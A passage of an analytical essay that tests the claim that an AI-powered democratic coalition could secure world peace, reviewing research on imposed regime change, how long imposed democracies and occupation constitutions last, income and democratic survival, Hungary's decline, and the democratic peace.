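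Regime change often fails even to produce a friendly government. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Downes and O'Rourke, 2016) finds that most cases either have no effect on the chance of a military dispute between intervener and target or increase it. The new leader has to please both the foreign government that installed him and the people he governs. Rwanda helped Laurent-Désiré Kabila take power in Zaire in 1997. Many Congolese resented the Rwandan soldiers who stayed. Kabila ordered them out the next year, and Rwanda invaded again.

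This is a serious problem for an argument that recommends regime change for the sake of peace. A defender could correctly reply that few of these targets became democracies, so the finding is little evidence of how an intervener and a real democracy would get along. But the argument then depends on the intervention creating a democracy, which it usually fails to do.

Covert operations have done no better. According to the Cato Institute, Lindsey O'Rourke found that covert operations during the Cold War replaced the leader 39 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for open interventions. In more than 55 percent of the covert cases, the government committed mass killings within ten years. Secretly helping one side in an election is more effective at getting that side elected, but it tends to reduce democracy afterwards. In Guyana, Forbes Burnham's party kept power using fraud techniques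 it had learned from the CIA. The covert work against autocracies that Amodei supports would have to avoid these results.

Each intervention also affects the autocracies that remain. After rebels overthrew Gaddafi with foreign help, North Korea's state news agency cited the need for "powerful nuclear deterrence". If a coalition used force against a few weak autocracies, the stronger ones might become better armed and less willing to bargain.

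### Iraq and Afghanistan

Iraq and Afghanistan are only two of 107 cases in a dataset that goes back to 1816, and generalizing from Iraq alone is the same mistake as generalizing from Japan. Still, both fit the pattern well. American forces took Baghdad in about three weeks in 2003, but Iraq had deep divisions between Sunnis and Shia and little experience of representative government. Sunni former soldiers fought to drive out the occupiers and restore Sunni rule.

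Downes and Monten wrote that by 2013 the Iraq War had killed about 4,500 American soldiers and, on conservative estimates, more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians. Its estimated cost was over $4.5 trillion, including interest and medical care for veterans. Freedom House rated Iraq as barely more democratic than before the invasion.

The United States invaded Afghanistan mainly to end its government's support for Osama bin Laden, and democracy was a secondary aim. Afghanistan was much poorer than Iraq. It is also evidence against the view that effort decides the outcome. By 2014 the United States had committed more money to rebuilding Afghanistan, adjusted for inflation, than it had spent on western Europe under the Marshall Plan, but the Taliban returned to power in 2021. Hamid Karzai, the president whom Washington had helped install, sent the US government his "extreme anger" as he left office.

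### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

When American forces seized Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, US officials described the operation as an arrest on drug charges. President Trump said the United States would run Venezuela until a transition. But Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as acting president. *Venezuela Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026* (The Rio Times, 2026) still lists her and the generals among those who hold power.

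Venezuela has not set an election date. In September, more than eight months after the raid, Washington considered the country not yet ready for an election (Rey Maté, *Sin elecciones a la vista*, RTVE, 2026). Trump and Rodríguez met for 15 minutes later that month and discussed the need for elections, which might take place in 2027 or 2028 (Runrun.es, *La reunión entre Trump y Rodríguez asomó la posibilidad de unas elecciones*, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio has said that the country first needs a new electoral authority (Nederr, *Delcy Rodríguez cede a agenda de EEUU, pero se reserva condiciones*). Rodríguez has promised elections, guarantees for protesters and a review of court cases, but she gave no timetable (Montero, *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela, pero no fija fecha*). Asked in November whether she would run, she answered "I don't know" (Mann, *Venezuela's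 Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open*, 2026).

So far this looks like the kind of intervention with the worst record, in which a foreign power removes the leader and leaves his system in place. It also fits Bueno de Mesquita and Downs's theory, since Washington is working with a government that largely follows its agenda. But Venezuela is a better candidate for democracy than Iraq was. It was a democracy for about four decades after 1958, and tallies the opposition collected from polling stations showed its candidate easily winning the 2024 presidential election. Eleven months is also too soon to judge, since West Germans waited four years after the surrender for their first national election.

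A strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, during an American and Israeli attack that began in late February 2026. Trump cited Iran's missiles and nuclear programme as reasons for the attack, and also urged Iranians to take over their government, which they have not been able to do. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him. Perry (2026), in *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession*, reported in August that Mojtaba had not appeared in public and that, according to Israeli officials, he had survived the same strike with severe wounds. Goat (2026), in *Who is in charge of Iran?*, describes factions competing to exploit his absence. By November, six men from a council of generals and bureaucrats dominated decisions, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* (2026).

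The attack has therefore changed who governs Iran without making the government democratic. According to a commentary in The Week's *What is Iran's 'Third Republic'?* (2026), the new order is likely to be paranoid and repressive, and how long it lasts will depend on whether it reforms or continues the repression. Nobody can yet say whether it will fall, or whether democracy or civil war would follow.

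The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the US military used Anthropic's Claude in the raid on Maduro and again in the attack on Iran, where it helped with intelligence assessments and identifying targets. Neither country's political future depends much on how well a model performed these military tasks.

### What an AI lead would change

AI could make invasions less deadly for the invader and more likely to succeed. Drones and robots could do many of the jobs in which soldiers died in Iraq, and better intelligence could raise the share of operations that remove the leader. With fewer casualties, voters might tolerate an occupation as long as the one in Japan after World War II. But easier victories could tempt leaders into wars with poor prospects. Gleditsch and his co-authors warn that short-term military success may encourage more interventions before the harm becomes visible.

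A large enough lead might also weaken Downes and Monten's paradox by making strong states vulnerable. China is much richer than Afghanistan, has a highly capable bureaucracy, and is more than 90 percent Han Chinese, so it meets more of the conditions for success than most past targets did. But it has almost no experience of competitive national elections, and it has nuclear weapons. Defeating it as thoroughly as the Allies defeated Germany could kill more people than any previous war.

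Occupiers often fail because they know too little about the country they occupy. American officers in Afghanistan depended on a small number of interpreters, and some Afghans gave them false information to get rid of personal enemies. An AI system that spoke every local language and compared thousands of reports could catch many of these lies. It would help less in choosing whom to support, because two clans can both have an honest claim to the same valley.

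AI could also do much of the work of a government. In Iraq, looters stripped many ministries in the first weeks, and the occupation authority then dismissed thousands of experienced officials because they had belonged to the ruling party. AI systems could have kept salaries paid, electricity running and tax records up to date while new officials learned their jobs. If the systems had stayed under foreign control, however, Iraqis could have elected a new government while Washington still controlled the services they cared about.

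Even poverty might become less of an obstacle. If growth came anywhere near Amodei's dream scenario of 20 percent a year, a poor country could reach middle income within a decade. South Korea's history suggests that higher incomes would help, but also that a country can grow rapidly for decades under an autocrat before it democratizes.

The coalition's leaders would still have their own reasons for intervening. If they needed a country's minerals or a site for data centers, a compliant autocrat would still be more useful to them than an elected leader who opposed them. AI might make the autocrat easier to keep in office, since he would need fewer local supporters. The coalition could bind itself by announcing an election date before an invasion and letting independent monitors run the vote, but it would have to accept the result even if an anti-American party won.

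Rival groups would still have to trust each other. In a country that is 60 percent one group and 40 percent another, the minority may fear that it will lose every election and then its rights. AI could help negotiators find a fair division of power and detect violations early. But someone would have to enforce the agreement after the occupiers left. If the majority controlled the army, the minority might prefer to keep its weapons.

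AI would have the most difficulty giving the new government legitimacy. People may reject a government because foreigners chose it, even if it runs the hospitals well. An occupier with powerful AI could suppress their resistance by reading messages and arresting organizers before they act, which would prevent some civil wars like those that followed past interventions. But the next government would inherit the occupier's surveillance system, which is the kind an autocrat needs.

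## Whether democracies created from outside last

A country that becomes a democracy under outside pressure can return to autocracy when the pressure ends. For universal peace to last, all democracies, new and old, would have to remain democratic. The causes of a democracy's survival also seem to differ somewhat from the causes of its creation, so a coalition that was good at creating democracies might be poor at sustaining them.

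### How long imposed democracies have lasted

Enterline and Greig (2005), in *Beacons of Hope?*, distinguished fully democratic imposed democracies from weakly democratic ones. They then studied how long 41 imposed democracies from about two centuries had survived. According to an E-IR essay summarizing the version they published in 2008, about 30 percent failed within ten years and another 30 percent in the following forty. That is a yearly risk of about 3.5 percent in the first decade and 1.4 percent afterwards.

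Whether the new democracies lasted depended largely on the strength of their institutions. About three-quarters of the weak democracies, which held elections but lacked the usual supporting civic institutions, failed within thirty years. Strong democracies that lasted twenty or thirty years, such as West Germany and Japan, seemed to survive indefinitely.

Democracy also lasted less often in socially divided countries. About 90 percent of the culturally homogeneous countries kept their democracy for ten years, compared with 50 percent of those with deep ethnic divisions. For religious divisions, the figures were 84 and 60 percent. There were only 41 cases, so some of these groups must be very small, and one more failure in a group of ten would lower its survival rate by ten points.

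Enterline and Greig acknowledge India as the large exception, since it remained a democracy for decades despite its many languages and religions. Muhlberger (2007) therefore suggests that civic institutions may matter far more than homogeneity. That seems plausible, but V-Dem has since reclassified India as an autocracy, which weakens the exception.

India also shows how broad the category is, because Indians wrote their own constitution after the British left. *Why Democracies Fail* (2007), a blog post, credits Muhlberger with a similar objection to counting Canada and New Zealand as imposed democracies. Dropping those two would barely change the ten-year failure rate, but a category that includes both self-governing settlers and defeated enemies isn't a good guide to what would happen in Iran.

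The figures give some support to Mill's prediction that freedom received from others would not last, but they don't show that imposing democracy caused the failures. New democracies are fragile however they begin, so a fair test would compare imposed democracies with homegrown ones of the same age and wealth.

### Constitutions written under occupation

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2008), in *Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul*, studied constitutions instead of elections. They identified 107 military occupations of independent states since 1816 and found 42 constitutions that the occupied countries adopted during an occupation or within three years of its end. These had a life expectancy of about 13 years, compared with 17 for constitutions in general. Most ended before the occupiers left or soon afterwards, and half of those that outlasted the occupation were replaced within two years.

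The four-year gap is smaller than one might expect. The sample also includes many constitutions that nobody intended to be democratic, since Russia was the occupier in 14 of the 42 cases, more than any other country. And a constitution can stay in force without the freedom it promises. Iraq's 2005 constitution is still in force, but Freedom House rates the country Not Free.

Elkins and colleagues argue that a constitution lasts only if the most powerful people in a country would rather keep it than gamble on a new one, because no outside court can enforce it against them. Citizens can also defend it against a leader who breaks the rules, if they have common knowledge of the violation. A well-known written rule provides this, because everyone can see when a leader has broken it and can expect others to object.

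An occupier tends to weaken this mechanism. Few citizens know or respect rules that foreigners helped write behind closed doors, and people have less reason to defend a constitution while foreign soldiers are doing it for them. Cuba's 1902 constitution allowed the United States to intervene if Cuban institutions failed. Rival factions refused to compromise, and each tried to get the Americans to intervene on its side.

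Japan's postwar constitution survived although Americans drafted most of it in a week. Japanese officials changed more of it than this suggests. They secured a second chamber of parliament and removed a clause that would have given the state ultimate ownership of all land. When Elkins and colleagues compared its rights with those in 63 constitutions in force by 1946, the closest match was Japan's own constitution of 1889, and the American one came sixth.

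Japan's politicians then had their own reasons to leave the constitution alone. The left wanted to keep Article 9, which renounces war, and the right wanted to keep the emperor. Each side disliked other parts of the constitution but risked losing what it valued if the other side rewrote it. Conservatives governed almost continuously after 1955, but amendments needed two-thirds of parliament, and the Socialists held enough seats to block them. The Socialists themselves lacked the votes to abolish the monarchy.

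An AI could draft a constitution in minutes and might predict which clauses rival parties would defend, but it could not create a party to defend them, such as a Socialist party with a third of the seats.

### Afghanistan after outside support ended

Afghanistan adopted a constitution in January 2004, two years after American-led forces removed the Taliban. It lasted about 17 years, at least as long as the average constitution. But the government could not fund or defend itself. Foreign donors covered roughly three-quarters of public spending, and the army depended on American air support and on foreign contractors to maintain its own aircraft.

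In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw from Afghanistan, in talks that excluded the Afghan government. President Joe Biden confirmed the withdrawal in April 2021, and contractors began to leave. Provincial capitals fell within days of each other that August, many after little fighting, and the Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August, before the last American troops left.

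The speed of the Afghan government's collapse fits the idea that people defend a political order when they expect others to defend it. A commander who thought neighbouring garrisons would surrender had little reason to risk his life defending his own, and that expectation could spread quickly once the Americans announced they were leaving.

Afghanistan is a less clear example of a democracy reverting, because it had little democracy left when the Taliban took over. Freedom House already rated the country Not Free. Only about 1.8 million of 9.6 million registered voters cast valid ballots in the 2019 presidential election, and the two leading candidates each held an inauguration. The Taliban also had sanctuary in Pakistan and took power by force, which a better constitution would not have prevented.

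Germany, Japan and South Korea, the famous successes, never faced the same test because American troops are still there. The troops now protect those countries from foreign enemies and no longer uphold their constitutions, but nobody knows how West German democracy would have fared if the Americans had left in 1950, with Soviet forces across the border. If a new democracy relied on the coalition's AI to pay salaries and run its army, the coalition could cause a similar collapse by switching it off.

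### Income and consolidation

Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, examined 135 countries between 1950 and 1990, which together had 101 periods of democracy and 123 of dictatorship. They counted a country as a democracy if it filled its government through elections that the opposition had some chance of winning. They found that income explained little about when dictatorships fell but a great deal about whether democracies survived.

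A democracy with income per person under $1,000 a year (in 1985 dollars, adjusted for local prices) had a 12.5 percent chance of falling each year and an expected life of about eight years. Between $1,001 and $2,000, the annual risk was 5.7 percent. No democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina in 1975, where income per person was $6,055, or roughly $18,000 today. Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years above that level, while 39 of the 69 poorer ones fell.

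Economic growth protected democracies as well. They fell at a rate of 5.2 percent a year after incomes declined and 1.6 percent after incomes grew. Democracies growing faster than 5 percent a year were, if anything, slightly safer than those growing more slowly, contrary to an old theory that rapid development leads to extremism.

Przeworski and Limongi suggest why wealth might help democracies last. Suppose rival groups can either share a country's income through elections or fight for all of it. Fighting is less tempting in a rich country because extra money is worth less to people who are already comfortable, and because a rich country takes longer to recover what a war destroys. This explanation is hard to prove, and education might explain part of the pattern, but Przeworski and Limongi found that income mattered even among countries with equally educated workers.

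Some economists think that income has no such effect. They argue that events centuries ago set some countries on a path toward both wealth and democracy, and that the link disappears once a study accounts for those lasting differences. If they are right, making a new democracy rich would not by itself protect it from collapse. In *Democracy, Development and the International System*, the political scientist Carles Boix reports that income alone correctly predicts a country's political regime in 76 percent of yearly observations since the Second World War, but always guessing "dictatorship" would have been right about 60 percent of the time in Przeworski and Limongi's data.

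Old democracies may survive because age has strengthened them or because the weak ones have already fallen. If 60 of 100 new democracies were secure from the start and the other 40 each had a 10 percent chance of falling every year, the group's yearly risk would start at 4 percent. After twenty years, only about five of the vulnerable democracies would remain, and the yearly risk among the survivors would be 0.75 percent, even though no country had become safer.

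Svolik (2008), in *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation*, used a statistical model to distinguish consolidated democracies, which no longer face a real risk of reverting to dictatorship, from those that have survived so far by luck. Richer countries were more likely to consolidate, and the type of executive and the kind of dictatorship that came before also mattered. Among democracies that had not consolidated, only recessions predicted when they would fall.

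Svolik also concluded that many existing democracies had consolidated, meaning that they could no longer fall. This is encouraging for universal peace, which requires democracies to last. But the model estimates consolidation from past data, and someone using it in 2005 would probably have classified Hungary as consolidated.

### Hungary's decline inside the European Union

Hungary became a democracy in 1990 and joined the EU in 2004, after meeting its political conditions. By 2010 it had held six free elections and was richer than Argentina had been in 1975. In the 2010 election, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53 percent of the vote and two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution without other parties' votes.

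Fidesz adopted a new constitution in 2011, filled the Constitutional Court with its own choices, redrew electoral districts and helped friendly businessmen acquire much of the press. In 2014 it kept two-thirds of the seats with about 45 percent of the vote. Freedom House downgraded Hungary from Free to Partly Free in 2019, and V-Dem began to classify it as an electoral autocracy. In its study of democratizations since 1960, the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, warns that the greatest danger to young democracies is elected leaders who, like Fidesz's, concentrate political and economic power in the executive.

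EU membership didn't prevent Hungary's democratic decline. Before 2004 the EU could keep Hungary out, but it has no procedure for expelling a member. It could suspend Hungary's voting rights only if all the other governments first agreed that Hungary had seriously breached EU values, and for years Poland's government promised to object. From 2022 the EU withheld billions of euros from Hungary instead.

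In April 2026 Hungarian voters voted Orbán out. The Tisza party, led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, won two-thirds of the seats under electoral rules Fidesz had written, and Orbán conceded the same night. Magyar became prime minister in May. Orbán's appointees still held the presidency and many senior judicial posts, and Magyar now has the same power to rewrite the constitution that Orbán used. Whether he leaves the courts and press more independent than he found them will be better evidence of Hungary's recovery than the election was.

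The result also makes it harder to say whether Hungary ever stopped being a democracy. V-Dem considered its elections too unfair for it to count as one. Under Przeworski and Limongi's rules, a country whose government loses an election and leaves office was a democracy all along. Hungary is therefore an example of a rich democracy reverting to autocracy only under V-Dem's classification. For the AI argument, it matters more that a member of a wealthy democratic union came close enough to autocracy for careful observers to disagree about whether it was one.

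### What the rates imply over the long run

Suppose autocracies become democracies at a yearly rate *a*, and democracies revert at a yearly rate *b*. The share of democracies stops changing when the two flows are equal. If *D* is that share, then *a*(1 − *D*) = *bD*, which gives

*D* = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

If 2 percent of autocracies become democracies each year (*a*) and 1 percent of democracies revert (*b*), the share of democracies eventually settles at two-thirds, whatever it was at the start. In a world of 200 states, that means about 133 democracies and 67 autocracies, with about 1.3 states changing in each direction every year. If a coalition made every state democratic but left the rates unchanged, the share would fall back toward two-thirds, covering half the distance in about 23 years. To keep 99 percent of states democratic, *a* would have to be 99 times *b*.

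Przeworski and Limongi's data give historical values for both rates. The last column below applies the formula to them.

| Income per person (1985 dollars) | Autocracies that democratized, per year | Democracies that reverted, per year | Long-run share of democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 0.7% | 12.5% | 5% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 2.5% | 5.7% | 30% |
| 2,001–3,000 | 2.8% | 3.8% | 42% |
| 3,001–4,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 33% |
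| 4,001–5,000 | 4.9% | 1.9% | 72% |
| 5,001–6,000 | 6.4% | 0.9% | 88% |
| 6,001–7,000 | 6.3% | 0.8% | 88% |
| Over 7,000 | 3.3% | 0% | 100% |
| All countries | 2.1% | 2.4% | 46% |

If countries kept switching between democracy and autocracy at the average rates from 1950 to 1990, fewer than half would be democracies in the long run. This is not a forecast, because the figures leave out the wave of transitions after 1990 and six countries that got at least half their income from oil. The long-run share of democracies depends heavily on income. If every country were rich and the pattern held, autocracies would gradually disappear.

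Universal democracy would take a long time to reach, however. If democracies never reverted and each of 80 autocracies had a 2 percent chance of democratizing every year, about 29 autocracies would remain after fifty years, and the expected number would not fall below one for more than two centuries.

The zero in the table also needs caution, because the data can't distinguish democracies that never fall from ones that last a thousand years on average. If rich democracies had a 0.1 percent chance of falling each year, there would still be a 48 percent chance of seeing no failures in 736 years of observation. If the yearly risk were 0.3 percent, that chance would be about 11 percent.

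With 190 democracies, a reversion rate of 0.1 percent a year would mean about one reversion every five years. The chance of none in fifty years would be 0.999^9,500, or less than 1 in 10,000. For even odds of fifty years without a reversion, the rate would have to be about 0.007 percent a year, at which a democracy would last nearly 14,000 years on average.

### Contagion and recovery

This calculation assumes that each democracy's fate is independent of the others', which is unlikely. *Democratic Domino Theory*, by the economists Peter Leeson and Andrea Dean, finds that countries "catch" about 11 percent of the average change in their neighbours' level of democracy, whether that level rises or falls. One reversion could therefore make others more likely.

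Contagion can make quiet periods longer and crises worse. Suppose reversions still averaged 0.19 a year but always came in groups of five. A crisis would then occur about once every 26 years, and the chance of none in fifty years would rise to about 15 percent. But five countries would revert together in each crisis, and they might support one another as autocracies. Contagion could also raise the average rate of reversions, which would take away some of the benefit of longer quiet periods.

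Support from other democracies could, however, help new democracies last. *What Makes Democracies Endure?*, a 1996 article by Przeworski, Limongi and two colleagues, includes a favourable international climate among the conditions for survival. In a world of democracies, a would-be dictator would have no foreign autocrat to turn to for money or weapons. Earlier attempts at democracy never had that advantage, so historical survival rates may understate how well democracies would last in the final stage of the argument.

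Other democracies could also help a country recover faster. With *b* at 0.1 percent and *a* at 2 percent, a reversion lasts fifty years on average, and about nine of 190 states are autocracies at any time. If help from abroad raised *a* to 20 percent, a reversion would last about five years. On average about one state would be an autocracy, and the whole world would be democratic about 39 percent of the time. Hungary's voters took 16 years to remove Orbán, so five years is ambitious but not absurd. A coalition that wanted to preserve a democratic world might therefore do better to focus on reversing failures quickly than on trying to prevent every one.

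AI could undermine this plan. If surveillance and automated police made new dictatorships permanent, *a* would fall to zero. For any positive *b*, the formula would then give a long-run share of democracies of zero, because every democracy would eventually become an autocracy and stay one. Przeworski and Limongi describe the opposite case, in which democracies never fall and dictatorships sometimes do, so every country eventually becomes a democracy.

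### Whether growth from AI would protect new democracies

A country with an income of $1,500 in 1985 dollars would pass Argentina's $6,055 in under eight years if its income grew 20 percent a year, as in Amodei's dream scenario, and in 47 years if it grew 3 percent a year.

A fast-growing democracy would therefore spend far less time in the dangerous range. Przeworski and Limongi list reversion rates for growing democracies at each level of income, from 4.4 percent a year between $1,001 and $2,000 to 1 percent between $5,001 and $6,000. At those rates, a democracy that grew by 20 percent a year would have about an 82 percent chance of reaching $6,055 without reverting, compared with about 29 percent for one that grew by 3 percent a year.

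Those figures apply to wealth from AI only if it would protect democracy as well as money from farms and factories did. The experience of oil states gives reason to doubt that it would. A government that sells oil can pay its army without collecting much tax, so it has less need to bargain with the people it would otherwise tax. Oil production also takes few workers, and a ruler can replace them with foreigners. Kuwait and Qatar became very rich without becoming democracies. Researchers still disagree about how much of this is due to oil itself, but Przeworski and Limongi considered the oil states different enough to leave six of them out of their analysis.

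Income from AI could be similar. If data centers and robots produced most of a country's wealth, a ruler could tax a handful of companies and ignore everyone else. A general strike would lose much of its force if machines could do the work, and ordinary people would have little that the government needed besides their votes.

Przeworski and Limongi's explanation for the safety of rich democracies also looks weaker in such an economy. Extra income might still matter less to people who were already comfortable, which would make a fight for dictatorship less attractive. But the destruction caused by a coup or civil war would be less of a deterrent, because a country that lost half its output could regain it in under four years by growing 20 percent a year. Whoever seized the data centers intact might not need to rebuild at all.

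Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a secure democracy when it found oil in 1969, and its parliament put the money into a public fund with strict rules on spending. Venezuela was also an established democracy when Hugo Chávez took office in 1999, but he used the oil boom that followed to reward supporters while weakening the courts and the opposition. The timing would be worse for the AI coalition's new members, because they would receive the money while they were still building the institutions meant to control it.

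A new democracy could try to copy Norway by giving every citizen a legal share of its AI income. A ruler who wanted to keep that income would then have to take it from millions of people, and they would all know. Elkins and colleagues think people can organize against clear violations, and this would be one. But citizens would still need some way to make a government with automated police back down.

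Many new democracies might own little AI. If they rented it from American companies, most of the profit would go abroad, leaving their governments less money to steal or to share with citizens. The coalition could tax those profits and return part of the money as aid. Citizens would then depend on voters in another country to keep paying, as Afghans did until 2021.

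## Whether peace would hold if every state were a democracy

Even if every autocracy became a democracy and none reverted, wars between states would stop only if the peace that some democracies have kept so far extended to all of them. Nobody has observed a world of only democracies. From 1816 to 2000, democracies made up between about 3 and 46 percent of states (Gartzke and Weisiger 2012, *Permanent Friends?*).

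### How the mix of states affects war

The simplest projection assumes that each kind of pair stays as warlike as it is now and changes only the number of each kind. In a large world where a share *p* of states are democracies, *p*² of all pairs are pairs of democracies, 2*p*(1 − *p*) are mixed and (1 − *p*)² are pairs of autocracies. Take the yearly risk of war in a pair of autocracies as 1, and suppose for illustration that it is 2 in a mixed pair and 0 in a pair of democracies. The average risk across all pairs is then

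4*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)².

| Share of states that are democracies | Pairs of democracies | Mixed pairs | Pairs of autocracies | Average risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| One-third | 11% | 44% | 44% | 1.33 |
| Half | 25% | 50% | 25% | 1.25 |
| Two-thirds | 44% | 44% | 11% | 1.00 |
| Nine-tenths | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.37 |
| All | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

If the usual findings about states and pairs of states are correct, the first democracies make war more common, because they turn pairs of autocracies into mixed pairs, which fight more often. War then declines as more states become democracies, but it doesn't return to its original level until two-thirds of states are democracies. Gleditsch and Hegre (1997) showed this in *Peace and Democracy*.

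The early rise depends on mixed pairs being the most war-prone. If they were only as dangerous as pairs of autocracies, the average risk would be 1 − *p*², which falls from the start. Gleditsch and Hegre found that democracies almost never fight each other but take part in about as many wars as other states do. They inferred that a democracy and an autocracy must be more likely to fight than two autocracies are. With the rates above and one-third of states democratic, democracies and autocracies have the same average risk across their pairs, 1.33.

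Fearon's *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (2013) suggests that a democracy has a motive to conquer a neighbouring autocracy, because doing so could save it years of spending on defence against that neighbour. Two democracies have less to fear from each other, because a democracy that conquered territory and denied its inhabitants the vote would cease to be a democracy. If that is the main reason democracies keep peace with each other, the peace should extend to a wholly democratic world, where no state would need to arm against an autocracy.

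The model supports the AI argument today. About half of the world's states are democracies, so the average risk is 1.25 and falls as more become democracies. Average risk always peaks before half of states are democracies, however dangerous mixed pairs are, as long as democracies don't fight each other. Later transitions also reduce risk more than earlier ones. When half of states are democracies, a country that becomes one lowers its own average risk by 0.5, because its risk falls with democracies but rises with autocracies. When nine-tenths are democracies, the reduction is 1.7.

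But Gleditsch and Hegre's two findings can't both hold once more than half of states are democracies. Each war between a democracy and an autocracy adds one to both groups' totals, so if democracies are the majority and never fight each other, the average democracy must fight fewer wars than the average autocracy. A democratic majority would therefore either fight less than autocracies do or start fighting among themselves. Gartzke and Weisiger's data end just before democracies become the majority.

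The model also gives all pairs equal weight, although neighbours fight far more often than distant states. The first democracy in an autocratic region mostly adds dangerous mixed pairs, even if the world as a whole is past the peak. Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder argue in *Electing to Fight* (2005) that the transition itself can also be dangerous, because states that hold elections before they have strong institutions are especially likely to go to war.

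Zero risk of war between democracies is another strong assumption. Suppose the historical record contained 100,000 yearly observations of pairs of democracies and no wars between them. If the true risk for each pair were 1 in 100,000 a year, there would still be a 37 percent chance of seeing no wars. A world of 200 democracies has 19,900 pairs, so at that risk it would have a war about every five years, which would be a large improvement on history but not universal peace.

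The pairs of democracies observed so far may also have been unusually easy to keep at peace. The political scientist Douglas Gibler argues that settled borders come first and make both democracy and peace more likely. Many of the pairs that universal democracy would add, such as China and India, have disputed borders. India and Pakistan both had elected governments when they fought at Kargil, in Kashmir, in 1999, and the Correlates of War project counts the fighting as a war. Doyle might not call Pakistan's government constitutionally secure, because its army had considerable independence from the prime minister, but many new democracies would have similarly independent armies.

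### Whether the peace strengthens as democracy spreads

The risk of war in each kind of pair of states may change as democracy spreads. In *Does Democracy Cause Peace* (1998), the political scientist James Lee Ray warned that researchers often overlook the problems with generalizing from pairs of states to the whole international system. *Peace and Democracy*, an encyclopedia entry that shares its title with Gleditsch and Hegre's article, adds that few studies have examined the whole system directly.

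In 2001 the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman argued that the peace between democracies had grown stronger over the previous two centuries. He read Kant as describing a long process in which states learn to settle disputes without war. A young democracy may not know whether its neighbour will keep a promise, but after fifty years of kept promises it has better grounds for trust. On this view, the early record understates how peaceful a world of mature democracies would be. However, the newest democracies would still need time to learn, and they would include most of the countries with the worst disputes.

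Democratic habits may also spread to relations between other states. Mitchell, Gates and Hegre (1999), in *Evolution in Democracy-War Dynamics*, argue that democracies bring their rules for settling disputes into international politics, and that these rules become more common as the number of democracies grows. For example, if most states accept court rulings on disputed borders, a government that ignores one may be isolated. Mitchell, Gates and Hegre agree that democratization may increase war at first, but they expect it to strengthen peace past a certain threshold.

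Oneal and Russett (1999), in *The Kantian Peace*, found a similar pattern in data on pairs of states. When more of the world's states were democratic, all pairs had fewer militarized disputes, including pairs without a democracy. If that effect is real, the simple model is too pessimistic, because autocracies would also become more peaceful during the transition.

Such claims are hard to test because war also affects democracy. Mitchell, Gates and Hegre point out that democracies tend to win their wars, so war can increase the share of democratic states. Researchers who ignored this might mistake an effect of war for a cause of it. Mitchell's earlier study, *The Systemic Democratic Peace*, addressed this by estimating two equations together, one for the effect of democracy on war and one for the reverse. She also repeated the analysis over overlapping periods of 30, 40 and 50 years, in case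 the relationship had changed. She found that more democracy meant less war.

Studies of the whole international system have only one world to examine. Democracy spread during the same two centuries in which countries grew richer, traded more and acquired nuclear weapons, so there are few independent tests of which change reduced war. In *Under Construction* (2014), Gartzke and Weisiger attributed much of the decline in war to economic development. *Built to last* (2016) reports errors in their tests and finds, after correcting them, that violence breaks out less often when democracies are materially strong.

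This last result helps the case for an AI coalition, but it doesn't clearly favour universal democracy. A group of democracies with material strength, meaning a large share of the world's power, might reduce war by spreading its norms or by frightening non-democracies. Only the spread of norms would still matter if every state were a democracy.

### Whether democracies would find new reasons to fight

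Gartzke and Weisiger expect the peace to weaken as democracy becomes common. Democracies facing powerful autocracies have a good reason to overlook their own quarrels, but they lose that reason once the autocracies are gone. When every country is a democracy, countries also can't use democracy to tell friends from enemies, and they might divide over religion, wealth or territory instead. Yugoslavia and China both broke with Moscow, although all three governments claimed to follow the same communist doctrine.

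They illustrate the idea with a computer model in which being a democracy is only a label. Each of 50 simulated states has one of two regimes and a position on a scale that could represent economic policy. States prefer others that resemble them, but a shared regime counts for less as it becomes more common. In each round, one state may conquer another and replace its regime, and then random changes occur.

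When democracies made up between 3 and 46 percent of the simulated states, pairs of democracies had conflict in 0.57 percent of interactions, pairs of autocracies in 0.83 percent and mixed pairs in 3.7 percent. These results resemble the real democratic peace, even though simulated democracies behave just like autocracies. Over the full range from no democracies to all democracies, the two kinds of matching pair had almost the same rate of conflict, at 0.77 and 0.78 percent. The model assumes that shared regimes lose importance, so it isn't evidence that they do in reality. It does show that the historical pattern could arise even if democracy itself does nothing to promote peace.

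The statistical test uses 634,684 yearly observations of pairs of states between 1816 and 2000. Gartzke and Weisiger looked at militarized disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting, and accounted for distance, alliances and military power. They report that the risk of a dispute between two full democracies almost tripled as democracies rose from 3 to 46 percent of states, though their published coefficient implies closer to a doubling. At 46 percent, the risk was about 0.06 percent a year, close to the 0.07 percent for a mixed pair.

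Two details weaken this result as a forecast of war. First, most militarized disputes kill nobody. In the 1970s, for example, Icelandic patrol boats and British warships rammed each other over fishing rights, and the two governments then reached an agreement. Gartzke and Weisiger reply, reasonably, that small disputes would be the first sign of a fading peace, but such disputes don't show that war would follow. Second, when the test accounts for the calendar year, the rise in disputes between democracies is no longer statistically significant. The gap between similar and dissimilar pairs still narrows, but something else that changed over time may explain why democracies had more disputes.

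Allan Dafoe, John Oneal and Bruce Russett replied in 2013. According to *Democratic Peace Holds After Correcting Data and Imputation Errors*, a summary of their article, they corrected the data and argued that the original tests hadn't directly addressed the question. In their own tests, pairs of democracies became more peaceful as the share of democracies grew.

*War on Democratic Peace* (Ray 2013) also objects to the theory, because two democracies are similar by definition and statistics therefore can't cleanly separate the effect of similarity from that of democracy. Ray adds that democracies with very different aims could still stay at peace, because they can make credible commitments and respect each other's ability to fight. If he is right, democracies that lost a common enemy would have more to argue about but wouldn't necessarily fight.

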